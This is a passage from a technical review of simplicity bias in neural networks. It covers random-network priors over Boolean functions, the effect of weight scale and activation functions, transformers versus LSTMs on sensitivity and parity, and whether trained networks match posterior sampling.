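Before that study, Yang and Salman had used large weights to argue that simplicity bias is not universal. Besides their ReLU networks, they sampled two-layer networks of the same width with erf activations. Repeated functions became rarer as the weight variance increased, and at σ_w² = 4 all 10,000 sampled networks computed different functions.

The lack of repeats means that no function is common, since one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would almost certainly have appeared at least twice. But the networks are still biased towards functions with low sensitivity. Without threshold terms, the infinite-width calculation for this two-layer network gives inputs that differ in one bit a correlation of 0.56, so they get the same label about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under a uniform prior. A sample of 10,000 draws is too small for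 this bias to produce a repeat.

Yang and Salman's stronger evidence comes from the 32-layer erf network mentioned earlier, also with σ_w² = 4, whose odd eigenvalues are all equal. Without threshold terms, erf networks are odd, meaning that reversing the sign of every input bit reverses the sign of the output. The 128 inputs then form 64 pairs with opposite labels, which allows 2^64 functions. Because the odd eigenvalues are equal, the outputs are white noise apart from this symmetry. After the cut-off, each of the 2^64 functions therefore has the same probability, so the function that copies one bit is as likely as any irregular odd function.

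For this setting χ₁ is about 1.5, well below the 4.5 of the tanh networks at σ_w = 8, but the correlation between inputs that differ in one bit still falls below 0.01 after 32 layers. A chaotic two-layer network can therefore keep a clear simplicity bias that a 32-layer network with the same weight scale has lost.

The bias can disappear completely, as in the infinitely deep tanh networks with a uniform prior mentioned earlier. Mingard and colleagues prove this for an infinitely wide network by taking the depth to infinity and then σ_w to infinity, with σ_b fixed, so that the correlation between any two inputs goes to zero. If σ_b instead grows with σ_w, staying at a tenth of its value, the correlation never falls below about 0.03, and the constant functions remain much more probable than the average function.

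### Counterexample or boundary

Mingard and colleagues reply that Yang and Salman's result belongs to the chaotic regime, and that practitioners don't normally train networks with such settings. They accept that the bias breaks down there. The two groups therefore agree on the facts but disagree about how much the counterexample matters.

This result refutes the claim that all random neural networks are biased towards simple functions, because a network built from standard parts, with independent normal weights, can have a prior with no preference for simplicity beyond that due to its symmetry. Any claim that random neural networks favour simple functions therefore has to specify the activation function, the scales of the constants and the depth.

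"Chaotic" is defined independently of simplicity bias, so the reply isn't circular. Researchers can calculate χ₁ from the activation function and the two scales alone, and Poole and colleagues defined it before anyone had sampled these priors. A χ₁ above 1 predicts that the bias should weaken with depth, and later sampling at different depths and weight scales confirmed this. The erf result therefore marks a boundary that researchers can calculate in advance. They can't yet calculate how quickly the bias fades beyond it, which the 2023 preprint lists as an open question.

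Useful networks tend to stay near the boundary because deep networks are hard to train far from it. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that χ₁ also governs the gradients, which training uses to adjust each weight. Their squared size changes by a factor of χ₁ for each layer they pass through on the way back from the output, so a χ₁ of 4.5 multiplies it by about three million over ten layers. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR10, networks trained successfully only if their depth was not much greater than the characteristic depth for correlations, which is longest near χ₁ = 1.

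This makes deep chaotic networks unusual in practice, but it doesn't rule them out. Mingard and colleagues trained their ten-layer networks at σ_w = 8 until they fitted every training example. Being easy to train also doesn't guarantee a particular prior, since settings slightly on the chaotic side of the boundary can train well too. The argument from practice supports a claim about the initial settings people usually choose, not about neural networks in general.

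## The effect of the activation function

Larger weights weaken the preference for simple functions in a tanh network but hardly affect it in a ReLU network. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) extended this comparison to seven activation functions and concluded that neural networks have no inherent preference for simplicity. They argue that every architecture has its own preferred level of complexity, and that ReLU is popular partly because its preferred level is low, like the complexity of many real tasks.

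### Random networks drawn as images

Their networks take two real numbers between −1 and 1 and return one real number, with no cut-off. Teney and colleagues drew the weights from a uniform distribution, using a common rule for initial weights multiplied by an adjustable factor. They then ran each network on a grid of 64 by 64 points, which turns its function into a greyscale image, and scored the image in three ways:

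- Fourier complexity is the average frequency of the waves that add up to the image, weighted by their size.
- Polynomial complexity is the same kind of average, with polynomials of increasing order in place of waves.
- Compressibility is the size of the dictionary that a Lempel-Ziv algorithm builds after the values have been rounded to ten levels.

The three scores correlated closely. The networks had one to six layers, and the range of weight factors depended on the activation function.

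| Activation function | Formula | Largest weight factor | Effect of larger weights and more layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 10 | Complexity stays low |
| GELU | x × P(Z ≤ x), with Z standard normal | 10 | Slight rise |
| Swish | x/(1 + e^(−x)) | 10 | Slight rise |
| SELU | a multiple of x above 0, of e^x − 1 below | 10 | Slight rise |
| tanh | tanh x | 50 | Large rise |
| Gaussian | e^(−x²/2) | 30 | Large rise |
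| Sine | sin x | 20 | Large rise |

Virtually all the random ReLU networks had low complexity. Width made no difference for any of the functions.

The compressibility score can stay flat as ReLU networks get deeper, even though deeper ReLU networks come closer to constant functions in the Boolean case. The score divides each function's own range of values into ten levels, so it does not depend on how wide that range is. A function that varies only between 5.00 and 5.01 gets the same score as one with the same shape that varies between −1 and 1, although a cut-off at zero would turn the first into a constant.

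Other components can override the effect of the activation function. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers within each layer to mean 0 and variance 1, removed the effect of weight size for all seven activation functions. Residual connections kept complexity low at every depth. Gating, which multiplies the output of each layer by a second learned signal, made complexity rise with depth and weight size even for ReLU.

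### The same comparison on Boolean inputs

These experiments used continuous inputs, but the infinite-width kernel gives a comparable result for long strings of −1 and 1. With one hidden layer and no threshold terms, the average Fourier degree of the output, weighted by variance, is

s = σ_w² E[φ′(σ_w z)²] / E[φ(σ_w z)²],

where z is a standard normal variable. Dividing s by the share of the variance that is not at degree 0 gives the average degree of the part of the function that varies.

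| Activation function | σ_w = 1 | σ_w = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GELU | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| tanh | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| Gaussian | 2.5 | 58 |
| Sine | 1.3 | 100 |

GELU is nearly linear close to zero and nearly identical to ReLU far from it, so changing the weight scale σ_w only moves the network between linear and ReLU-like behavior. Large weights turn tanh into an abrupt jump, and the average degree then grows in proportion to σ_w. With sine, larger weights produce more oscillations, and the average degree grows as σ_w².

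At σ_w = 1, the varying part of a tanh or GELU network has a lower average degree than that of a ReLU network. This fits the observation in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) that trained tanh or GELU networks gave smoother predictions than ReLU networks, whose outputs can have kinks. ReLU therefore doesn't always give the simplest functions. Unlike tanh and GELU, it gives functions whose complexity does not depend on the weight scale.

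Sine networks can also be almost as complex as white noise on short inputs. If the threshold terms in the hidden layer are spread evenly over a full period of the sine, the outputs on two seven-bit inputs that differ in r bits have a correlation of e^(−2σ_w² r/7). Degree 0 has 39 per cent of the variance at σ_w = 1 and 0.8 per cent at σ_w = 4, practically the same as for white noise. Larger weights bring the prior still closer to uniform.

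### Preferred complexity or weaker simplicity bias

The supplement to *Neural Redshift* states the claim formally, in three parts:

1. For each architecture and distribution of weights, there is a number c such that a random network has complexity c with very high probability.
2. The complexity of a trained network rises or falls with c.
3. Of two architectures, the one whose resulting complexity is closer to that of the target function generalizes better.

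This claim is about typical draws, whereas that of Valle Pérez and colleagues is about the probability of individual functions. Both can be true of the same network. For example, the ten-layer tanh networks with σ_w = 8 nearly always computed complex functions, but each of the simplest functions was still far more probable than the average function. A high average complexity is therefore not evidence against a bias towards simple functions.

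An architecture that made individual functions of medium complexity more probable than simpler ones would refute the bias towards simple functions. Images of continuous functions cannot show whether one exists, because no exact function recurs. On the Boolean cube, the eigenvalue theorem of Yang and Salman comes close to ruling out such an architecture among wide, fully connected networks, at least if degree is the measure of complexity. The theorem allows exceptions only between even and odd degrees. For instance, a sine network without threshold terms has no constant part, so it favours degree 1 over degree 0. Otherwise, changing the activation function can weaken or remove the preference for low degrees, but cannot reverse it.

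The first part of the formal claim also implies that the complexity of random networks should cluster around one value. The two-dimensional ReLU networks did cluster this way. On Boolean inputs, however, P(K) was nearly flat for the tanh networks with σ_w = 1, so a single number c does not describe their prior.

Only some of the activation functions in the table have been tested directly on Boolean inputs. Sampling experiments have compared ReLU with tanh and with erf. As in *Neural Redshift*, larger weights raised complexity for the S-shaped functions but not for ReLU. For GELU, Gaussian and sine, the figures above come from infinite-width calculations, and the experiments in *Neural Redshift* used real-valued inputs.

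### Tests on trained networks

Teney and colleagues tested the second and third parts of the claim by training networks on tasks of increasing complexity. In one task, the input was a list of integers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on their sum modulo 10, 7 or 4. With a smaller modulus, the label changes more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks fitted the training data in all three versions but generalized only with modulus 10. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations solved all three versions after the researchers tuned a constant that multiplies each neuron's input. With Gaussian activations, the best value of this constant increased as the task became more complex.

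Some activation functions failed even after tuning, so matching the complexity of the target is not enough. Teney and colleagues describe a good match as "beneficial but not sufficient". The third part of the formal claim allows no exceptions, so it is stronger than the evidence for it.

A second experiment added a strip of grey pixels to images of handwritten digits. In the training data, both the shade of the strip and the digit predicted the target value. Networks with low initial complexity relied on the shade, the simpler cue, while accuracy on the digits peaked at intermediate complexity.

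Teney and colleagues made a more direct link to random sampling by training networks to reproduce a photograph and then shuffling the weights within each layer, which preserves the weights' sizes but destroys their arrangement. After shuffling, ReLU networks returned to low complexity, while tanh, Gaussian and sine networks kept some of the complexity they had gained in training. This suggests that these three kinds of network store part of that complexity in the size of their weights.

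They also built a network with no preference among frequencies by adding up waves of fixed frequencies with random heights and phases. It could fit all the pixels it was trained on, but its predictions for the others looked random. This network is a continuous counterpart of the learner with a uniform prior over Boolean functions.

### Learned and designed activation functions

If the best level of complexity depends on the task, it should be possible to find better activation functions for particular tasks. Teney, Jiang and colleagues searched for them automatically (*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, 2025). They represented the activation function as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with that function held fixed, and an outer loop moved the points to reduce the error on held-out data. Each round began with new random weights, so that the function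 would also work in later training runs.

The size of the improvement varied widely between tasks:

- For image classification, the search gave little improvement over ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it ended at a curve very similar to GELU.
- When the same kind of network had to predict the class as a number, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, rose from 53.1 to 57.2 per cent.
- On 16 datasets of tables, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned functions closed the gap.
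- On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned, sine-like function converged about ten times faster than ReLU networks.
- A single function learned for 22 algorithmic tasks together reached an average accuracy of 61.5 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for ReLU.

In the number-prediction task, more accurate networks tended to compute more complex functions. This supports the complexity explanation, but the search optimised accuracy and may have changed other properties too. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, ReLU and the learned activation functions gave different accuracies at the same measured complexity. An activation function learned for one dataset could also do badly on another. The one learned on the CIFAR photographs lowered accuracy on MNIST digits in the number-prediction task from 76.7 to 57.6 per cent.

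The algorithmic tasks are the closest of these to the Boolean setting, because their inputs are strings of 0s and 1s. But each string encodes two numbers with a single 1 in each half, so only 729 of the 2^54 possible strings occur in addition modulo 27. And these experiments measure the accuracy of trained networks rather than estimate P(f).

*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar search to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Learned activation functions made training two to three times faster on four-digit addition and on a task with nested arithmetic. Few of these gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the learned functions did worse than the standard design. On a collection of simple children's stories, next-token accuracy changed by −0.1 to +2.4 percentage points, depending on model size.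 The standard activation function is therefore close to the best for ordinary text but far from the best for arithmetic, at least in models this small.

Other researchers have designed activation functions by hand, mostly for networks that store a single image by mapping coordinates to brightness. These networks need high frequencies to reproduce sharp edges. A common choice is sin(ω₀x), where a larger ω₀ allows higher frequencies but also makes the function steeper. *HOSC* (2026) proposes a periodic function that separates these two effects. *Spectral Gating via Damped Oscillations for Adaptive Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) derives its activation function from the physics of a damped oscillator.

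The activation function does not always matter this much. *From Frequency Bias to Spectral Balance* (2026) found that small ReLU, tanh and sine networks all learned low frequencies first under standard initial weights. The sine network lost most of this bias only after its first layer was rescaled, which fits the effect of weight scale in random networks. *FreIE* (2025) reports that changing the activation function did not usefully reduce the bias towards low frequencies in forecasting tasks, and that linear models also showed this bias.

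### Threshold neurons and spiking networks

Spiking networks are an extreme case, because each neuron's output jumps between two values. The neurons in the model of Araya and colleagues become sign neurons when there is a single time step and the firing threshold is zero, and the behaviour of sign neurons on Boolean inputs is easy to calculate. If 1 per cent of the bits of a very long input flip, a single sign neuron changes its answer 6 per cent of the time. Adding one wide hidden layer of sign neurons raises this to 16 per cent, and adding two raises it to 26 per cent. ReLU networks with one or two hidden layers change their answer about 6 per cent of the time.

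A shallow threshold network can therefore still favour functions of low sensitivity, in line with the low-degree theorem of Araya and colleagues. In their simulations of spiking networks, the number of layers seemed to affect sensitivity more than the number of time steps. When they trained three-layer spiking networks on images, the networks became less sensitive to flipped inputs than they had been with random weights, and sensitivity fell more for MNIST than for CIFAR-10.

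## Convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks

Fully connected networks treat all input positions alike, but networks designed for images and text usually don't. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every place in an image, a recurrent network processes its input one item at a time, and a transformer computes a weighted average over all positions for each position. Researchers know much less about the priors of these architectures than about those of fully connected networks. Most experiments measure how complex a typical random network is, and very few estimate the probability of a particular function.

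### Labelling 1,000 photographs

In their 2018 paper, Valle Pérez and colleagues tested one convolutional architecture with random weights. It had four layers, 200 filters per layer and ReLU activations. They drew the weights 250 times and recorded how each network sorted the same 1,000 CIFAR-10 images into two classes. There were 2^1000 possible labellings, too many to rely on counting repeats, so they estimated each labelling's probability from the Gaussian process for convolutional networks. Labellings with a higher critical sample ratio, meaning that they changed more often between nearby points, had lower estimated probabilities.

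As in other image experiments, each estimate is the combined probability of all functions that produce the same labelling, so it is only an upper bound on P(f) for any one of them.

As in the Boolean plots, a preference for low entropy may explain part of the correlation. The plot doesn't show whether the network prefers simple labellings among those that split the photographs evenly.

A second measurement in the same paper partly addresses this, because it starts from real labels. The group randomized a growing share of the labels on 10,000 images and estimated the probability of the whole labelling under the untrained network's prior. This probability fell by many orders of magnitude as the share of random labels grew. It fell similarly for a fully connected network with one hidden layer, so the result doesn't depend on convolution.

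### Local filters and pooling on Boolean inputs

The eigenvalue calculation for fully connected networks can be adapted to show how local filters affect the prior over Boolean functions. In a simple example, the input is a ring of seven bits, each −1 or 1, and each filter reads three neighbouring bits at a time. The network uses ReLU without threshold terms, and each of the seven positions has its own output weights. With infinitely many filters, the kernel is the average of seven three-bit ReLU kernels, one for each window.

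The products χ_S are still eigenfunctions, but the eigenvalue depends on the positions of the bits in S as well as their number. It equals the three-bit eigenvalue for that degree times the fraction of windows that contain every bit in S. Two adjacent bits share two of the seven windows, two bits with one bit between them share one, and two bits farther apart share none. The same method works for a second layer of three-bit filters, which widens the window to five bits.

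| Product of two bits | One convolutional layer | Two convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|
| adjacent | 0.0117 | 0.0101 |
| one bit between them | 0.0059 | 0.0055 |
| two bits between them | 0 | 0.0010 |

The total variance is 1 in both columns. In a fully connected network, all 21 products of two bits have the same eigenvalue. With two convolutional layers, the eigenvalue for products of adjacent bits is about ten times that for products of the most distant bits.

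The zero in the table holds for any number of filters, because the output of a one-layer network is a sum of functions that each depend on three neighbouring bits. By the argument used earlier for parity, a network can compute the XOR of two bits only if its output has a nonzero coefficient on their product. The XOR of two bits with two others between them therefore has probability 0, although the XOR of two adjacent bits has a positive probability. The parity of all seven bits is also impossible until a third layer widens the window to the whole ring.

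The kernel, and therefore this prior, would be the same if each position had its own filters, because the separate output weights remove any correlation between positions. Sharing filters does matter if the network pools by averaging each filter's activations over the seven positions before the output, because rotating the input bits around the ring then leaves the output unchanged. The 128 inputs fall into 20 groups under rotation, so a network with pooling can express at most 2^20 functions, or about a million, and cannot copy a single input bit.

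Pooling also moves the prior towards constant functions. In the one-layer network, it raises the constant term's share of the variance from 38 to 81 per cent, because averaging cancels much of the variation between positions. The remaining variance depends only on the number of 1s and on how often bits one or two places apart agree.

### Random transformers and LSTMs

The main comparison of random sequence models is *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, by Bhattamishra, Patel, Kanade and Blunsom. They gave transformers and recurrent networks strings of bits and read one yes-or-no answer at the end. The recurrent networks were mostly LSTMs, which carry a memory from one bit to the next and use learned gates to control what it keeps. The transformers were encoders, in which every position can use information from the whole string.

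Bhattamishra and colleagues used eight string lengths from 5 to 200, with most of the main results at length 20. They drew the weights in four ways:

- uniformly between −10 and 10
- from a normal distribution with standard deviation 10
- from the normal version of Xavier initialisation, a common practical rule that makes weights smaller in wider layers
- from the uniform version of the same rule

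They drew between 75 and 1,000 networks for each combination of depth, width and other settings, depending on the compute required. For strings longer than 10 bits, they estimated each network's sensitivity from 10,000 random strings.

With either kind of large weights, most transformers had a sensitivity close to zero, while the LSTMs had a wide range of much higher sensitivities. Under a uniform prior, nearly every network would have a sensitivity of about one half, and even the LSTMs were below that. With Xavier weights, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

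Adding layers raised sensitivity in both LSTMs and transformers, but when the weights were large and uniform, even 12-layer transformers were far less sensitive than one-layer LSTMs. Transformers were less sensitive when they were wider or had longer inputs. The LSTMs' sensitivity changed little with width and stayed high for 200-bit inputs.

Inputs of length 7 were short enough for Bhattamishra and colleagues to compute whole truth tables, which they did for 200,000 networks. Sensitivity correlated with entropy, the critical sample ratio and the size of the shortest formula. The difference between the architectures is therefore unlikely to be specific to one measure, although these measures overlap a good deal.

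They also searched for parity. The earlier figure of about 1 in 30,000 LSTMs comes from a sample of 10 million two-layer networks reading five bits, in which parity appeared more than 300 times. It never appeared among 10 million transformers, so its probability in those transformers is below about 3 × 10^−7 with 95 per cent confidence, at least 100 times lower than in the LSTMs. This doesn't show that transformers disfavour parity compared with a uniform prior, because 10 million samples from a uniform prior would almost certainly not have included parity either.

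### Which design features could cause the difference

The weight scale is one possible explanation. Weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 have a standard deviation of 5.8. At a width of 64, this corresponds to σ_w = 46 in the scaling used earlier for tanh networks, which were strongly chaotic at σ_w = 8. Xavier normal weights correspond to σ_w = 1. LSTMs use S-shaped activation functions, which make nearby inputs diverge when the weights are large, and they apply the same weights at every bit. Transformers use ReLU and layer normalisation, which both greatly reduce the effect of weight size. The large gap with large weights may therefore be due as much to activation functions and scale as to recurrence or attention. None of the four weight schemes has an intermediate scale that could separate these explanations.

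Recurrence gives a direct reason for parity to be more common. A recurrent network can compute parity with one bit of memory, which it flips whenever it reads a 1. Weights that do this reliably work for strings of any length, so parity's probability need not fall sharply with string length as it does in wide ReLU networks. However, the search covered only five bits.

Attention has the opposite effect. Each attention head scores all n positions, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses those shares to average the positions' contents. If the shares are fairly even, flipping one bit changes the average by only about 1/n. If the network's weights are large, one position's share tends to be close to 1. Bhattamishra and colleagues saw this concentration in their random transformers and suggested that it might explain the low sensitivity. Transformers whose attention always picks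 a single position can compute only the functions computed by circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers, and such circuits have low average sensitivity.

### Why sensitive functions take up little parameter space

A more general explanation comes from Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*. A transformer can compute parity in principle, because layer normalisation can undo the dilution by 1/n. If the activations' standard deviation is tiny, dividing by it magnifies small differences between inputs. Hahn and Rofin multiply the largest magnification in each layer to get what they call the blowup B(x), and prove that

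C × (average of B(x)²) ≥ s √(n/log n) − H/n.

Here s is the function's sensitivity, H is the number of attention heads, and C grows with the size of the weights. For parity, s is 1, so the blowup or the weights must grow with n. For the majority function, s shrinks as 1/√n, and for copying one bit it is 1/n. In both cases the right-hand side stays small, so neither function needs a large blowup on average.

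Random weights seldom produce a large blowup. The standard deviation of d numbers is close to zero only if all of them nearly coincide, so d − 1 differences must be small at once. The probability that it falls below a small value ε therefore shrinks roughly as ε^(d−1). A small random change to the weights also usually destroys such a coincidence. Hahn and Rofin prove that, for transformers much wider than they are deep, even a tiny random change to the weights produces an expected squared change in the output of at least about s on long inputs. For a transformer that computes parity with outputs of −1 and 1, this error is as large as the error from replacing every output with 0.

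Weights that compute a sensitive function on long inputs must therefore be isolated, and together they fill only a small volume. Hahn and Rofin use this to explain why random transformers have low sensitivity. The explanation is also consistent with the effect of width, since a larger d makes a large blowup rarer. Their theorems apply to encoders in the limit of long inputs, so they don't predict the size of the effect at 20 bits.

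Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, turned the argument into a statement about the prior. They counted the strings on which no single flip changes the answer. A function drawn uniformly at random has one such string on average. They proved that a random transformer with L layers and width D has, with probability 1, at least

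n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

of them once n is large enough. Parity has none, so its probability goes to zero. But neither does the function that copies the first bit, which is about as simple as a function can be. The theorem rules out both, even though their sensitivities are at opposite ends of the scale.

Two conditions limit what this implies for P(f) as defined here. First, Kövér and colleagues require the output to be at least a fixed distance from zero, whereas the Boolean experiments use only its sign. If a transformer's output has the correct sign for the first bit but shrinks toward zero as strings get longer, the transformer fails their test but still computes the function. Second, "large enough" can be very large. For two layers of width 64, the formula gives a number of strings greater than the number that exist until n reaches 65.

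Practical layer normalisation also adds a small constant to the variance to avoid division by zero. Kövér and colleagues show that, with this constant, a transformer can compute only constant functions on long enough inputs, again if answers must keep a fixed distance from zero. For two layers and an added constant of 10^−5, the bound on the blowup rules out non-constant functions only from around 10^10 bits, even with its other factors set to 1. Their experiments are better evidence for inputs of ordinary length. Random transformers of many shapes had sensitivities concentrated near zero under uniform, normal and both Xavier initialisation schemes.

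### Differences after training

Random networks and trained networks can differ, so results from training are only indirect evidence about the prior. In one experiment, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. These labels fix 1,000 of about 10^12 answers, and the networks' biases determine the rest. Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures but ended much lower in the transformers.

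Hahn and Rofin linked this preference to the shape of the loss, the error that training reduces. They trained transformers on part of the truth table of a random ten-bit function and used the models' predictions to complete it. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals. New transformers trained on the completed functions were also more robust to small weight changes than those trained on the originals. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites a similar result for non-Boolean functions by Vasudeva and colleagues, who found that lower sensitivity is associated with greater robustness and flatter minima.

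Low sensitivity doesn't fully predict which tasks each architecture learns. LSTMs generalized well on the parity of all 40 bits, while transformers failed. Transformers generalized on sparse parity, the parity of 4 chosen bits out of 40, but LSTMs fitted the training data and did no better than chance on new strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues also mixed the two tasks in one dataset of 30-bit strings, with the first bit showing which rule applied. The LSTMs learned only the full parity and the transformers only the sparse one.

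The transformers' success fits a preference for low sensitivity, since the sparse parity has a sensitivity of only 0.1. But the researchers say this preference doesn't directly explain the success. A recurrent network can compute full parity with two memory states but needs more for sparse parity, because it must also track which positions matter. Memory may therefore explain the LSTMs' failure equally well. Two other results go against the low-sensitivity hypothesis. The architectures performed similarly when the strings varied in length, and transformers trained to classify the sentiment of real sentences were no less sensitive than LSTMs.

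The theory also sorts tasks by difficulty only roughly. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses it to classify parity as hard and majority and sparse functions as "easy", but notes that "easy" means only that the theory doesn't predict difficulty. For instance, the transformers of Bhattamishra and colleagues failed to learn one sparse function, the parity of 5 bits out of 100.

Newer experiments show that the transformer's bias towards simple functions can help or hurt. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers learn sparse parities and sparse majorities of an odd number of bits better than LSTMs do when noise corrupts the input bits. On Boolean functions more generally, transformers fail to learn a noise-robust solution, and controlled experiments with modified loss functions linked this failure to the bias.

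In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (fully connected networks). Each task was to compute the parity of about half of the relevant input bits, sometimes with wrong labels mixed in. The transformers coped better with wrong labels but struggled as the number of bits grew. The perceptrons coped better with more bits and kept improving with more data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting, and the two also differed in learning rate and regularisation.

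Writing out intermediate steps can make parity much easier for a transformer. If it writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step needs only the previous answer and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin found that such a transformer tolerated small weight changes even with inputs of around 300 bits. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) bases its theory on a similar decomposition, in which k − 1 two-bit steps compute a function of k bits. These steps give a transformer something like the running memory that a recurrent network already has.

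### Small recurrent networks with different wiring

The wiring inside a recurrent network also affects which functions it can learn. In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, Talpir and Schneidman trained all 64 wirings of three neurons on all 256 functions of three bits, and all 4,096 wirings of four neurons on all 65,536 functions of four bits. The input set the neurons' starting states, and an output neuron read the result after three steps. They made ten attempts at each combination of wiring and function, each from new random weights.

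Every wiring learned the two constant functions, but only a small share of the four-neuron wirings could learn most of the other functions. Wirings with short loops, in which two or three neurons feed back into one another, learned more functions than other wirings with the same number of connections. Wirings learned fewer functions when some of their neurons sent nothing to the rest of the network.

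Talpir and Schneidman measured the share of wirings that learn a function, which is different from the function's prior probability P(f). They trained on the full truth table and recorded whether any of ten attempts succeeded. A wiring therefore counts as learning the function even if only a tiny fraction of its weight settings compute it, while P(f) depends on that fraction.

### Where direct estimates are missing

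The only direct estimate of P(f) for a single function in these architectures comes from the parity search in five-bit LSTMs. For transformers, the same search gives only an upper limit. There seems to be no published count of whole Boolean functions for convolutional networks. Bhattamishra and colleagues could have produced one for sequence models from their 200,000 seven-bit truth tables of random transformers and LSTMs, but they pooled many depths and widths and reported complexity instead of how often each function appeared. Nobody has therefore tested the 1/rank law or the exponential relation on these architectures the way Valle Pérez and colleagues did on fully connected networks.

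| Architecture | Weights | Input | Sample | Measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer convolutional | random | 1,000 photographs | 250 networks | critical sample ratio | Estimated probability of a labelling falls as the ratio rises |
| Convolutional, one or two layers | random, infinitely many filters | 7 bits in a ring | none (calculation) | Fourier terms | Products of neighbouring bits have larger eigenvalues |
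| Transformers and LSTMs | random | 5 to 200 bits | 75 to 1,000 networks per setting | sensitivity | Lower in transformers, with a smaller gap under Xavier weights |
| Transformers and LSTMs | random | 7 bits | 200,000 networks | formula size, entropy, critical sample ratio | All three correlate with sensitivity |
| LSTMs | random | 5 bits | 10 million networks | count of parity | About 1 in 30,000 |
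| Transformers | random | 5 bits | 10 million networks | count of parity | None found |
| Transformers and LSTMs | trained | 40 bits, random labels | 20 datasets, 100 runs each per architecture | sensitivity | Lower in transformers |
| Transformers and perceptrons | trained | noisy parities | at least 5 runs per setting | number of bits in the parity | Transformers handle noise better, perceptrons handle larger parities better |
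| Recurrent, 3 or 4 neurons | trained | 3 or 4 bits | all 64 or 4,096 wirings | number of functions learned | Short loops increase it |

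## Whether the prior predicts what training finds

Practical networks get their weights from training, so the prior matters for them only if it affects what training produces. Several of the researchers who sampled random networks hypothesized that training finds each function about as often as that function appears among random networks that fit the training data. If they are right, the prior and the data are enough to predict roughly which functions training finds.

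Training here means gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on the training examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each change from a small random batch of those examples.

### The posterior for zero training error

Suppose the training data S consist of m inputs with their correct labels. Someone draws random networks until one labels all m inputs correctly. The probability that this network computes f is

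P(f | S) = P(f)/P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise,

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. This is the posterior over functions. If f was a thousand times as probable as g in the prior and both fit the data, f is still a thousand times as probable in the posterior. The search takes 1/P(S) draws on average, and P(S) is at least the prior probability of the target function. A target with a prior probability of one in a million therefore takes at most a million draws on average.

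Suppose a two-input perceptron without a threshold term has only one training example, the input 10 with the label 1. The functions that fit it are OR, x₁, and "x₁ and not x₂". Their prior probabilities are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to P(S) = 1/2. Dividing each by P(S) gives posterior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

Gradient descent never changes w₂, because the second input bit is 0 and so w₂ doesn't affect the output. It raises w₁ only if w₁ is too low, and the final function depends on where w₁ stops. With initial weights drawn from a standard normal distribution and very small steps, the probabilities are as follows.

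| Procedure | OR | x₁ | x₁ and not x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling until the example fits | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient descent, stopped as soon as the label is correct | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Gradient descent on squared error with a target output of 1, run until it converges | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Gradient descent on cross-entropy, run without end | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the second row, half of the runs start with a negative w₁ and stop with w₁ barely above zero, so a negative w₂ outweighs it. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling as w₁ grows, so w₁ eventually outweighs any w₂. Even in this tiny case, the answer depends on the loss and the stopping rule. The hypothesis is therefore an empirical claim rather than a theorem. It claims that such differences are small compared with the enormous range of P(f) in larger networks.

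Training and random sampling can match exactly if the network must produce a particular real-valued output instead of a correct label. In the third row, training ends with w₁ at exactly 1, and sampling random weights conditioned on w₁ = 1 gives the same probabilities. In an infinitely wide network, if gradient descent on squared error changes only the last layer, the trained outputs also have the distribution of the Gaussian process conditioned on the target values. If training changes every layer, the result is generally not a posterior, because the correction that training adds to the initial function follows the neural tangent kernel, while the initial function still follows the ordinary kernel.

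### Counting trained Boolean functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the hypothesis on their seven-bit ReLU network with one target function of LZ complexity 84. Each training set contained 118 of the 128 inputs, so 1,024 functions fitted it. They trained from many random starting points, counted how often each function appeared, and averaged over training sets. They compared these frequencies with posteriors from the Gaussian-process approximation and found close agreement, with some scatter. They called the evidence promising but said the question needed much more work.

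Plain SGD often failed to fit all the training examples, even after many thousands of steps, so the experiments used a variant called advSGD. It keeps a running score of how badly the network has recently done on each training example and puts high-scoring examples into the next batch of ten more often. This almost always reached zero training error. Adam also worked, but only with squared error. Plain SGD's failures are a departure from random sampling, which eventually finds a fit if the network can express one, but the hypothesis concerns only the runs that succeed.

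The agreement also depended on the scales chosen for the Gaussian process. It was good with σ_w = σ_b = 10 and significantly worse with both at 1. In a ReLU network, raising both from 1 to 10 mainly makes the threshold terms in later layers matter less. Because the scales could be adjusted, the good match is less impressive than one made with the actual initial scales would be. Valle Pérez and colleagues also suspected that SGD finds flat regions of the loss more often than their volume warrants, and named this as a possible main source of error.

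### Training networks with a weaker simplicity bias

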